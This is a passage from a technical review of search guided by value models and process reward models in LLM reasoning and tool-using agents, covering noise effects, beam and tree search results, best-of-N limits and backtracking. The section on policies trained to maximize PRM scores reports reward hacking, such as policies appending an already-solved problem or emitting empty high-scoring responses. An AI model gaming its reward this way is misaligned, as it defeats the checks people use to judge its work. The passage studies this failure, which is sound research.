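If all n candidates were equally good and had equal, independent noise, each would have a 1/n chance of scoring highest. Making one better can only raise its chance, so the correct prefix scores highest at least as often as it would in a random draw, however large the noise or the pool. When Δ is twice σ, it scores highest about 71 per cent of the time in a pool of eight, compared with 12.5 per cent at random. In a pool of 101, far beyond the formula's limit, it still does so about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent at random.

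The decline from 71 to 32 per cent comes from adding only wrong candidates. When a policy writes more candidates, it usually adds correct ones too. If a share p of them is correct, the odds that a candidate with score r is correct are

p/(1 − p) × exp(Δ(r − m)/σ²),

where m is halfway between the two true qualities. These odds rise with r, and a larger pool tends to have a higher top score. Under equal noise, a larger pool therefore makes the selected candidate more likely to be correct, even though its score becomes more inflated.

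Search does harm only if the errors differ between candidates. Suppose one correct prefix has a value of 0.7, 100 wrong ones have a value of 0.5 each, and the search keeps only the prefix with the highest score.

| Noise on the correct prefix | Noise on the wrong prefixes | How often the search keeps the correct prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.015% |
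| Random choice | Random choice | 1% |

Large noise on every prefix makes the search much less useful, but it still does eight times better than chance. When only the wrong prefixes have large noise, the search does almost 70 times worse than chance. The highest score among 100 wrong prefixes is then about 1.0 on average, which the correct prefix could reach only with an error of six standard deviations, so a very high score is evidence that a prefix is wrong.

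A few consistently overrated prefixes can have a similar effect. Suppose the noise is 0.05 for every prefix, but five of the 100 wrong prefixes are written in an unfamiliar style that adds 0.3 to their scores. The correct prefix then wins only about 0.4 per cent of the time, even though the value model is accurate on the other 95 wrong prefixes. A beam that keeps eight prefixes still retains the correct one about 98 per cent of the time, because the five overrated prefixes can't fill it. These shared errors become more harmful when the search extends each kept prefix in many ways and the new candidates inherit the overrated style.

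Unfamiliar reasoning is one plausible cause of these unequal errors, since a value model may score familiar correct steps accurately and unusual wrong ones erratically. Errors can also be unequal on familiar problems. *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) reports that PRMs systematically overscore solutions that end incorrectly. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues report in *OC-PRM* that PRMs often give too much credit to incorrect steps.

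Perplexity also fits this account, because it gives good scores to fluent or repetitive text whether or not the reasoning is sound. If Llama's and Mistral's losses in accuracy are real, they are evidence of systematic errors that equal noise could not produce. Dalal and colleagues illustrate the losses with 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly at width 1 and incorrectly at width 4. The wrong solutions consistently had better perplexity scores than the correct ones. But a search that selects for perplexity should find better-scoring solutions whether they are right or wrong, so the comparison should also include questions on which the wider search corrected a mistake.

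### When larger budgets lower accuracy

Ugadiarov and colleagues found that AlphaZero-style search performed worse as they increased the width and depth of the tree and the number of simulations together. They tested it on GSM8K and Game of 24, using Llama2-7B and a value model trained on the final outcomes of sampled solutions.

| Budget | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy, % | Game of 24: tokens | Game of 24: accuracy, % |
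|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500–2,000 | 56.0 | 200–2,000 | 74.4 |
| Medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3 |
| Large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9 |

The 3.1-point fall on GSM8K is several times the variation between settings within a budget level, but the 1.4-point fall on Game of 24 is only slightly larger than that variation. At the large budget on GSM8K, the search did no better than using the same value model to choose the best of 32 complete solutions. That method scored 53.4 per cent using about 3,500 tokens.

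In the trees that led to wrong answers, a few steps received most of the visits, and this imbalance grew with the budget. A different rule for distributing the simulations, with the same value model, raised accuracy at the large budget to 58.4 per cent, so the value model wasn't the only cause of the errors. The original rule seems to have amplified early scores that a more even distribution of visits could have corrected.

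A wider comparison found little benefit from search, though no outright decline. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Choosing the best of eight complete solutions by the PRM's last score gave an average accuracy of 72.7 per cent. Beam search reached 71.9 per cent and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2, although both generated considerably more text. At least one of eight independent solutions was correct for 79.8 per cent of problems, so the PRM sometimes ranked an incorrect solution above a correct one.

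Some of their methods relied more heavily on single scores. A greedy search that kept only the best next step reached 71.6 per cent with six candidates per step and 71.2 per cent with 20. Greedy best-first search reached only 46.0 per cent. It always continues from the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, so it compares prefixes of different lengths. An early prefix with no mistakes yet can outscore a nearly complete solution, and the search completed fewer solutions than the other methods.

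Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between the PRM's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. They conclude that the PRM is less reliable early in a solution, but even perfect values would correlate less with correctness there, because the outcome is less certain. The correlations were also lower on problem sets outside the PRM's training data, but those sets may also differ in difficulty.

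*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about unfamiliar subjects. The researchers used the same Qwen PRM to guide a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, and treated MATH as familiar to the PRM and the other test sets as unfamiliar. On samples of 100 problems, beam search remained competitive on MATH as the budget grew. When the search ranked prefixes by the product of their step scores, accuracy began to fall at a beam width of about five on OlympiadBench and about three on ScienceQA.

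Their results on the larger test sets also show where part of the damage occurred. Each beam search kept five prefixes, continued each in five ways and ended with five solutions. The program then returned either the highest-scoring solution or the most common answer. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | One sample | Beam search, highest score | Beam search, most common answer | Five independent samples, most common answer |
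|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.6 | 38.5 | 41.1 | 35.4 |
| ScienceQA | 56.0 | 44.8 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1 | 31.1 | 46.7 | 40.9 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 44.2 | 38.0 | 56.6 | 54.6 |

On the three sets outside mathematics, returning the highest-scoring solution was worse than taking a single sample. But a vote among the beam search's five solutions was better than a vote among five independent samples, so the selections during the search had improved the set of solutions. The harm came from picking the highest-scoring solution at the end, which made a difference of 17.3 points on ScienceQA.

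The results also depended on what the score measured. Fadeeva and colleagues trained a second model on prefixes from the MATH training problems to predict the share of sampled continuations that succeed. Beam search with these value estimates reached 64.8 per cent on ScienceQA and also beat a single sample on the other four sets. This model wasn't trained on science questions either, so the unfamiliar subject can't fully explain why the step scores failed. A PRM can rate a step highly for correctly restating the problem, even if the step brings the solution no closer to an answer.

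### The ceiling on best-of-N

Best-of-N can stop improving even with an unlimited number of samples. The simplest case is a value model that only accepts or rejects complete solutions. Let p be the policy's success rate on a problem, T the share of correct solutions that the model accepts and F the share of wrong ones that it accepts. With enough samples, the program will almost certainly find an accepted solution, and the probability that it is correct is

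pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives this ceiling for an imperfect verifier. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.69 on a problem the policy solves one time in five and 0.08 on one it solves one time in a hundred. Most accepted solutions to the harder problem are wrong because the policy generates far more wrong solutions than correct ones.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) and Agrawal and colleagues describe wrongly accepted solutions as imposing the ceiling and wrongly rejected ones as mainly increasing the number of samples needed. This distinction holds exactly only if F is zero. Otherwise the ceiling depends on F/T, so rejecting more correct solutions also lowers it. In the example with p = 0.2, reducing T from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers the ceiling from 0.69 to 0.53.

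Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts from the same verifier can raise or lower the ceiling. In one example in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, voting over many verdicts lowers it from 0.561 to 0.500. Voting removes random variation between verdicts, so if the verifier accepts a wrong solution more often than not, the vote accepts it every time. In another example, random variation had caused the verifier to reject many correct solutions, and voting raises the ceiling from 0.460 to 0.526.

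The same arithmetic explains why a solution found after many failures deserves less trust. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the expected share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises with the number of attempts needed. If a verifier accepts every correct solution and 1 per cent of wrong ones, about 3 per cent of accepted solutions are wrong on problems where one attempt in four passes, and about 64 per cent are wrong where one in 64 passes. When people checked accepted solutions for that paper, they also found more errors where more attempts had been needed.

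In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the limit of resampling for programming. They used a small set of unit tests as the verifier and a larger set as the standard of correctness. Weaker models wrote a larger share of programs that passed the small set but failed the large one. Several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each wrong program returned, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero.

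A value model with graded scores has no single acceptance threshold. As N grows, the top score rises, so the result depends increasingly on the few solutions with extremely high scores. Accuracy can keep improving if most of these solutions are correct, but it can fall towards zero if the highest scores go to a kind of wrong solution that the model overrates, as in the example with unequal noise. The model's average error is a poor guide to which will happen.

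### Policies trained to maximize PRM scores

Training a policy to maximize PRM scores applies much stronger selection than choosing among a few samples. Each update makes high-scoring text more likely, so the policy can move towards solutions it would almost never have written before. Unlike a PPO critic, a fixed PRM that supplies the reward is not updated on the failures that result.

*PAPO* (2026) reports how one such run failed. The reward came from a PRM that graded responses against a rubric, with no separate check of the answer. Accuracy rose normally to 44.0 per cent over the first 300 steps. It then stopped improving, and responses became much longer because the PRM gave wordy answers higher scores. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 per cent within 100 steps as the reward reached its maximum of 1.0.

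In *ScalePRM* (2025), the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps for two types of PRM that write out their judgements. The policy had learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different problem that it had already solved. The reward model gave the whole response the maximum reward, although the attempt at the given problem had failed.

How a program combines the step scores also affects what the policy learns to exploit. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on human step labels and used it to train three Qwen models. Reinforcement learning normally adds up all future rewards, and training with this rule collapsed almost immediately. The PRM gave high scores to steps that described an approach and low scores to wrong steps in the solution itself, so the policy could get more reward by describing how to solve a problem without solving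 it. In other cases it wrote only a single step or nothing at all. Counting only the lowest step score prevented the early collapse.

PRMs trained in different ways can fail at different times. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a policy trained with a supervised PRM learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that still scored highly. With a PRM trained without labels, the failure came much later, around the 100th iteration, and the responses became short but remained sensible.

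Outside mathematics, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) compared the PRM's reward with actual success throughout training, using a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts at the tasks. The reward on validation data kept rising, while the success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this to the policy moving too far from the text the PRM was trained on. Training several PRMs on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores kept rising.

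## How to search with a value model that may be wrong

Without a value model, a program can sample complete solutions independently and return the most common answer. Guided search is worth using only if it does better than this with the same amount of computation.

### Whether to search by value at all

Few comparisons hold computation equal, and Yu and colleagues' did not. For each problem, Fadeeva and colleagues report the number of tokens generated and the estimated computation in trillions of operations. Their generator had 1.5 billion parameters, and their value models had about 7 billion. The accuracies are averages over five test sets.

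| Method | Tokens | Computation | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 5 independent solutions | 2,928 | 9 | 53.0 |
| Vote among 25 independent solutions | 14,778 | 45 | 56.2 |
| The same, with votes weighted by PRM score | 14,791 | 253 | 59.4 |
| Beam search on step scores, highest score | 19,837 | 339 | 46.0 |
| Beam search on value estimates, then a vote | 12,639 | 217 | 60.7 |

Beam search on value estimates beat the plain vote among 25 solutions by 4.5 points while generating slightly less text. But it used almost five times as much computation, because scoring text with the large model took far more computation than writing it with the small one. The same computation could have produced about 120 independent solutions. A vote among those might have closed part of the gap, since going from 5 to 25 solutions had added 3.2 points. Scoring adds proportionally less computation when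 the generator is larger. For example, scoring with a 7-billion-parameter model adds only about a tenth to the computation needed to write with a 70-billion-parameter one.

Tree search can also do much better than choosing among complete solutions when the task is familiar to the value model. On Game of 24, Ugadiarov and colleagues scored 54.1 per cent by choosing the best of 32 complete solutions, using about 2,500 tokens, and 84.3 per cent by tree search with a similar number of tokens. Early selection probably helps so much on this task because a wrong first operation often makes the puzzle unsolvable.

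If an exact checker exists but takes a lot of compute to run, the value model's scores can be used only to decide which solutions to check first. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, propose working in rounds with growing compute budgets. Each round generates new solutions, ranks all unchecked ones by score, checks the top few and stops at the first that passes. On problems with at least one correct sampled solution, this method used 2.9 times less compute on competition mathematics and 5.5 times less on programming than the most efficient fixed plan that also solved them all.

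Their compute guarantee assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, which is false if the value model overrates a style of solution. Even then, the program never returns a wrong answer, and checking every solution limits the wasted compute. If a check takes three times as much compute as writing and scoring a solution, checking every solution takes at most four times the minimum.

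### Why DeepSeek-R1 used neither

DeepSeek-AI decided against both process reward models (PRMs) and tree search when it trained its reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning with neural reward models: the policy learned to score highly without solving the problems. Retraining the reward models would have taken substantial computation and complicated training.

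*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the company's further reasons for abandoning the two methods early in development. For PRMs, it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Tree search over tokens had a far larger space to search than in chess, and limiting the extensions of each node could trap the search in a local optimum. The value model was also hard to train, so the language model could not keep improving through its own searches.

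These reasons mostly concern training, where the policy adapts to errors in the scores. They are weaker reasons against using a fixed value model for a few selections at test time. But the company's results show that strong reasoning doesn't require a value model. Training with rewards from rules that checked answers and format raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and voting among several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The company also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but it limited preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage because longer use led to reward hacking.

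During this training, the responses became longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches, so some of the search moved into the response itself. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed search trees from models' reasoning about a game and found that models that searched more won more often. One model also won more at a higher reasoning-effort setting, which produced larger search trees. The paper treats this as causal evidence that more search leads to more wins, but the setting may have changed other parts of the reasoning too.

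Later work has weakened one of DeepSeek-AI's objections. *DeepSearch* (2025) brings tree search back into training with checkable rewards. It uses nodes of 256 tokens, so a response of 16,384 tokens involves at most 64 choices instead of one per token. Of the four node lengths tested, from 128 to 1,024 tokens, 256 gave the best balance of coverage, stability and computation.

The objection about value models still holds. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues still list computation and reward quality as the two bottlenecks of tree search, and say automatic step labelling is confined to narrow domains such as mathematics. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends beam search for hard questions when the compute budget is small, best-of-N for simple tasks when it is large, and tree search only when the reward model is at least 90 per cent accurate.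 That threshold is a rough guide at best, because measured accuracy depends on how similar the test solutions are to one another.

### Finding the useful width

A developer who decides to search can find a safe width with a pilot:

1. Collect a few hundred problems with known answers, of the kind the program will face in use.
2. Run the search at widths such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and write independent solutions with the same computation for comparison.
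3. At each width, record the accuracy of the returned answer and the coverage of all finished solutions.
4. Cap the width at the smallest value beyond which neither measure clearly improves.
5. Confirm the choice on new problems, to avoid selection bias.

If coverage keeps rising while accuracy falls, the search still finds correct solutions but the final selection step fails to pick them. If coverage falls, the search is discarding good prefixes.

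Dalal and colleagues suggest a quicker pilot that only compares width 2 with width 1. Their own results show why a single drop in accuracy should not decide the choice of width. With PRM scores, Mistral's accuracy at widths 1 to 4 was 42.3, 50.8, 47.9 and 51.2 per cent, with standard errors of about three to four points, so the fall at width 3 is probably noise. Width 2 would still have been a sensible cap, because its accuracy was within half a point of width 4's with a quarter of the candidates per step.

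Running every width on the same problems reduces the noise, but the results may still be inconclusive. Suppose that, of 200 problems, width 4 solves 30 that width 2 misses and misses 20 that width 2 solves. The gain is 5 percentage points with a standard error of 3.5, which is too uncertain to establish that the wider search is better. Wide pilots also take a lot of compute. Dalal and colleagues needed about a week on a single A100 GPU to run one subject with one random seed at width 4.

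They also propose treating a small gap between the two highest scores as a warning sign, which can be checked without known answers. When their search used perplexity as the score on biology questions, the gap was below 0.1 in 44.3 per cent of 2,770 selections. A small gap can mean that the score hardly distinguishes the candidates, but it also occurs when the candidates are equally good. A large gap doesn't show that the score is reliable, because a badly overrated prefix also produces one.

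### Random selection and one-time rollouts

Yu and colleagues tested two ways of relying less on the scores within beam search. The first is the random draw that kept valid prefixes more often than the OVM's own choice did. Its formula is

probability of choosing prefix i ∝ exp(scoreᵢ / T).

At T = 0.1, a prefix that scores 0.1 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be kept. At T = 1, the same advantage requires a difference of 1, the largest possible between two probabilities.

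The second method has the generator complete each candidate once, and the value model scores the completed solution. The search then ranks the candidate by

λ × (score of the completed solution) + (1 − λ) × (score of the prefix).

The table shows the percentage-point change in how often a selection kept at least one valid prefix (one with a successful continuation), compared with choosing the highest scores.

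| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, left out of training | Level 5, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, T = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random, T = 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random, T = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Rollout, λ = 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Rollout, λ = 0.75 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| Rollout, λ = 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

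Random selection requires no extra computation and helped most on the difficulty levels that training had left out. But the figures are for individual selections, so they don't measure how many more problems a complete search would solve. They also depend on keeping eight of 64 prefixes, and a nearly random draw is much riskier when the search keeps only one.

As T grows, the search gets closer to writing 64 candidates at every step and discarding 56 of them at random. If a high T works best in the pilot, the value model is contributing little, and independent sampling would produce about eight times as many finished solutions for the same amount of generated text.

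Rollouts give smaller gains and require more computation. For a ten-step solution, completing every candidate at every step multiplies the generated text by about 5.5. The same value model scores the completed solutions, so the method does not provide independent evidence. It probably helps because a finished solution is easier to judge, which would explain why ignoring the prefix score (λ = 1) worked best. The program can also include the completed solutions in a final vote.

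### Sequential halving in tree search

To stop a few steps from receiving most of the visits in AlphaZero-style search, Ugadiarov and colleagues replaced its rule for choosing among next steps at the current prefix:

1. Take the log-probability of each candidate step under the policy and add random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Keeping the M highest sums is equivalent to drawing M different steps from the policy.
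2. Divide the simulations equally among the remaining steps.
3. Drop the lower half, ranked by the sum from step 1 plus a multiple of the estimated value.
4. Repeat with the survivors until one step is left.

With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, each step first gets one simulation, then the best four get two more each, and the last two get four more each. This keeps a step from using up most of the budget because one early score happened to be high.

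On GSM8K, accuracy at the small, medium and large budgets was 55.1, 57.9 and 58.4 per cent, and on Game of 24 it was 71.6, 83.4 and 85.3. The old rule did slightly better at the small budgets and worse at the large ones. Ugadiarov and colleagues describe this as restored scaling, but on GSM8K the last increase of half a point took more than twice as many tokens and is smaller than the variation between settings. Removing sequential halving from one configuration lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 1.7 for removing the noise.

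The method makes better use of a fixed budget, but it still relies on the value model. The multiplier in step 3 is at least 50, so a lead of 0.1 in estimated value outweighs a hundredfold difference in probability under the policy. If the value model overrates everything in a branch, more simulations there will keep producing estimates that are too high. Both tests used value models trained on the kind of problem being tested, so they don't show how well the method works on unfamiliar ones.

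### Sampling steps and voting

Verifier-guided self-consistency, the method of Fadeeva and colleagues, never compares partial solutions with each other across the beam. It writes each solution separately:

1. The generator proposes a next step.
2. One model estimates the probability V that the step is correct, and a second estimates the probability Q that the solution will succeed from there.
3. The program accepts the step with probability (V × Q)^α. Otherwise it asks for another proposal, up to five in all.
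4. If it has rejected all five, it draws one of them at random, favouring those with higher acceptance probabilities.

The program repeats this for five solutions and returns the most common answer. The exponent α sets how far to trust the scores. If V × Q is 0.54 for one step and 0.45 for another, the first step is 1.2 times as likely to pass at α = 1 and 6.2 times as likely at α = 10.

At α = 10, the method averaged 63.1 per cent accuracy, 2.4 points above the best beam search with a vote. It used about as many tokens as a vote among 25 independent solutions, but over six times the computation. On ScienceQA, which neither scoring model was trained on, it reached 70.3 per cent, compared with 63.4 for the 25-solution vote.

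A comparison of the components gives the best evidence that the selection rule itself matters. Beam search and the random acceptance rule used the same scoring model, number of solutions and number of candidates per step. With only step scores and a final vote, beam search averaged 57.0 per cent and the random acceptance rule averaged 61.8 per cent.

Fadeeva and colleagues also added random noise to the scores and found the method comparatively stable. But the test does not cover a value model that consistently overrates one style. Independent solutions could then all share that style, and the vote would return their shared mistake. The theory is also limited. If the scores are right, the accepted steps follow the intended distribution exactly, but this does not cover the steps for which the program fell back on step 4, about 46 per cent of them at α = 1.

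### How small errors multiply

A value model can be nearly right about every prefix and still distort a long solution. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show this for a simple sampler that chooses each next step with probability proportional to

(policy's probability of the step) × (score of the resulting prefix).

With true values, this rule samples exactly from the policy's correct solutions. The average value of the next steps, weighted by the policy, then equals the value of the current prefix, so the values cancel along the path. Learned scores need not agree in this way. At each intermediate prefix s, a factor remains:

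V̂(s) / Σ π(a|s) V̂(s, a),

where V̂ is the learned score and the sum is the average score of the next steps. The factors multiply over the length of the solution.

In one example, the policy writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a response is correct if it contains no *c*. Every correct response should be equally likely. Suppose the value model overestimates the value of prefixes ending in *a* by 5 per cent and scores all others correctly. The sampler is then 1.05 times as likely to choose *a* as *b* at every step. After 50 steps, it is 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5 times as likely to have written fifty *a*'s as fifty *b*'s.

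This factor compares the two most extreme responses. A typical response changes little, and the average number of a's rises only from 25 to 25.6. But the distortion grows with the square root of the length, and over 5,000 steps the average shifts by 1.7 standard deviations. This happens without training or bootstrapping, so even a fixed value model with small errors can cause it.

In a second example, the value model scores each step one step late. When the sampler chooses a step, all the candidates have the same score, so the scores have no effect and the sampler behaves like the unguided policy. The delayed score is useful only as information about the step already taken. A similar delay seems to have affected the critic that lowered its score when the solver identified a contradiction, rather than at the mistake that caused it.

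### A random walk that can delete steps

Rohatgi and colleagues make use of such late information by letting the program go back. Their algorithm, VGB, treats all possible partial solutions as a tree and moves through it at random:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current prefix. (The proof needs this pause.)
2. Otherwise, give deletion of the last step a weight equal to the current prefix's score.
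3. Give each possible next step a weight equal to its probability under the policy times the score of the prefix it would produce.
4. Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.
5. After a fixed number of moves, return the text if it is complete, or start again.

Suppose the current prefix scores 0.4 and two next steps are equally likely. If they lead to scores of 0.6 and 0.2, their weights are 0.3 and 0.1, and the program deletes the last step half the time. If both lead to a score of 0.1, their combined weight is 0.1, and the program deletes the last step 80 per cent of the time. Deletion becomes likely when the next steps score much lower on average than the prefix.

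Backtracking also removes the accumulated distortion. The weight of each link between a prefix and its extension, in both directions, is the policy's probability of writing the longer text times that text's score. Over a long walk, the time spent at any text is proportional to the total weight of its links. A complete solution has only one link, whose weight depends on the solution's own probability and final score. Errors in the scores of intermediate prefixes therefore affect how long the walk takes, but not how often it visits one complete solution relative to another.

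This works fully only if a checker supplies the final score. Otherwise the program has to score complete solutions with the value model too, and nothing corrects the scores that are too high.

The main guarantee assumes such a checker and requires that every other score be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For a solution of H steps, the number of moves then grows roughly as

H² × (1 + ε)⁴.

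If the scores are wrong by a factor of up to two, the last term is 16 for a solution of any length. The walk may end at an incomplete text, so the program needs up to about H attempts, which brings the total to H³. A known refinement reduces this to H². Ignoring constant factors, H² is 2,500 moves for a solution of 50 reasoning steps and 25 million for one of 5,000 tokens.

In experiments on the three-letter task, VGB matched the distribution of correct responses better than the simple sampler did, and its advantage grew with response length. VGB also found correct responses faster on a task where values are hard to learn at many positions but the missing information appears later, which is the situation where backtracking should help most.

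Rohatgi and colleagues then trained a small language model to write balanced brackets, using training data with few round ones. They had it complete a prompt made only of round brackets. No setting of the two competing methods was both more accurate and more varied than VGB. The prompt was unfamiliar to the language model, but the value model had trained on 10,000 completions of it, so the experiment hardly tests a value model on unfamiliar text.

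When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the intended range of lengths better, by about twice the standard error of the difference. It did no better on the types of data in the tests, and its small lead in variety could easily be due to chance. The benefits mostly came with extra computation. To save time, the program also stopped at the first complete text, a shortcut the proof does not cover. None of these tasks involved writing anything like a long mathematical solution.

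### Can the assumption hold on unfamiliar paths?

A value model is unlikely to meet the requirement on every score. If it gives 0.5 to a prefix with a true value of 0.001, the ratio is 500, and its fourth power is about 60 billion. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee that requires bounds only on averages. At each step, over prefixes of correct solutions, the average of score divided by true value and the average of true value divided by score must both be at most 1 + ε.

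The first average has a simple meaning. Correct solutions pass through a prefix in proportion to its probability times its value, so the average equals

(policy's average score at that step) ÷ (policy's success rate on the problem).

Developers can measure this on problems with known answers, and the results so far are discouraging. On AIME, the Qwen PRM's average score for Llama-3.2-1B was about 0.24, roughly 60 times the model's actual success rate of 0.4 per cent. Such inflated scores slow the walk. For a ten-step solution, the walk would spend one-twentieth of its time at correct solutions if the values were perfect, but only about 1/1,080 if intermediate scores were on average 60 times the success rate. Dividing all scores by 60 would not solve the problem, because nearly finished correct solutions would then score far too low.

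The second average becomes large when the value model underrates a correct but unusual approach. Suppose a tenth of correct solutions pass through a prefix with a value of 0.8 but a score of 0.01, and all other scores are right. The average is then about 8.9. Under the weaker guarantee, the number of moves can grow with the sixth power of this average, which is about 500,000. The guarantee also ensures only that the program won't make most correct solutions too improbable.

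Ordinary training does not ensure either condition. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that small average errors on the policy's own text and small absolute errors in the scores are not enough for any efficient algorithm to guarantee useful results. Backtracking therefore protects against small or late errors that would multiply over many steps. If the value model is wrong by large factors on unfamiliar paths, the walk can take too long to be practical.

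### Choosing a remedy

| What the pilot shows | What to try | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent solutions with a vote do as well for the same computation | Stop using the value model | No help where the policy almost never succeeds |
| Coverage rises with width, but accuracy falls | Vote among the finished solutions | Answers must be easy to compare |
| Coverage falls with width | Cap the width, then try random selection weighted by score | A pilot for each new kind of problem |
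| Finished solutions get much better scores than prefixes do | Complete each candidate once before selecting | About 5.5 times the text for ten steps |
| A few steps get most of the visits in tree search | Sequential halving | No extra text, but still relies on the scores |
| High-scoring steps make no progress | Add estimates of future success, accept steps at random and vote | A second model, trained on sampled continuations |
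| Scores fall only after a mistake has had consequences | Backtracking with VGB | Moves grow at least with the square of the length |
| An exact checker is available but expensive | Use scores only to order the checks | Wasted checks if wrong solutions score highest |

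## Learned action values in agents that use tools and websites

An agent can't take back an order or restore an overwritten file by deleting a step, as VGB can with a reasoning step. Monte Carlo rollouts therefore take more resources or become impossible when steps act on a website, a file system or another service. Developers often learn values from logs of earlier attempts instead, usually by bootstrapping. All four ingredients of the failure known from deep reinforcement learning can then occur together.

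### States that cannot be restored

In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate Android phones. The agent receives a screenshot and writes a command, such as a click at given coordinates, and a shopping task allows up to 20 commands. Crediting each command as VinePPO does, with nine continuations from the start and nine from each of the 19 intermediate screens, would take 180 continuations. These would use up to 1,890 commands if the program can restore every screen exactly, or up to 3,600 if it has to replay each attempt from the home screen.

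Replaying the same actions may not lead back to the same screen, because pop-ups appear at random and pages don't always load fully. The sites also change over time. Bai and colleagues report that one shopping site often blocked their agent and another no longer accepted the Enter key. Neither problem had appeared in earlier tests of the same tasks.

An agent's tool fees can exceed the cost of its computation. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) estimate that an agent answering one question with 20 web searches spends $0.10 on the searches and about $0.004 on generating text with a 20-billion-parameter model. Generating continuations in parallel doesn't reduce the fee for each search.

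An agent on a website has to choose between two buttons before it sees either resulting page, so its value model has to estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, instead of scoring the next prefix. The logged result of an action may also be out of date, for example if a product has since sold out. Pure text generation avoids this cause of error.

### A web task with an unlogged action

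Suppose an agent must buy a blue kettle, and its value network is trained on a log of 1,000 attempts by an older agent. From the search results, the agent can filter by colour, which succeeds 70 per cent of the time, or open the kettle's page directly. In the log, the older agent always selected blue on that page and added the kettle to the basket, which succeeded 60 per cent of the time. It never clicked "Buy now", which immediately orders a red kettle and so always fails. The network still scores this click 0.9, because clicks on similar buttons came just before most of the successes in the log.

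If the training target takes the maximum over actions, the kettle's page gets a value of 0.9, so the agent opens it instead of filtering, clicks "Buy now" and receives the wrong kettle.

Averaging over the policy's actions helps at first. If the policy clicks "Buy now" 2 per cent of the time, the page's target is 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.606, close to the true value of 0.588, and filtering still looks better. But if training then makes the policy favour actions with high scores, it will click "Buy now" more often. Once it does so more than a third of the time, the target exceeds 0.7, while the true value has fallen below 0.4. An averaged target can therefore end up with much the same error as one that takes the maximum, because the policy gradually comes to choose the highest-scoring actions.

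### Training targets from ILQL to Digi-Q

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced ILQL, a method that trains action values for language models on fixed logs. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trained action values for tasks with several turns of interaction, and Digi-Q later adapted that approach to agents that operate phones. All three methods train Q(s, a) towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V(s′), but they estimate V differently.

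| Method | One action | Target for V(s) | Maximum over actions | Guards against overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | A token | A high expectile of Q over logged actions | Approximately, over logged actions | Lower of two Q estimates, and a loss against unlogged tokens |
| ArCHer | A whole turn | Average Q over actions sampled from the policy | No | Slowly updated target networks, and new attempts during training |
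| Digi-Q | A phone command | Average Q over actions sampled from the policy | Only when training the policy, over 16 candidates | Frozen features, slowly updated target networks, and candidates from a model that imitates the log |

An expectile is an average that gives more weight to errors on one side. ILQL fits V by weighting squared errors by τ where Q is above V and by 1 − τ where it is below. If a state has two equally common logged actions with Q-values of 0.2 and 0.8, V is 0.5 at τ = 0.5, 0.74 at τ = 0.9 and 0.79 at τ = 0.99. As τ rises, V approaches the Q-value of the best logged action, and "Buy now" never enters the target. However, most long histories have only one logged action, so the network has to generalize from similar histories to learn which alternatives are better.

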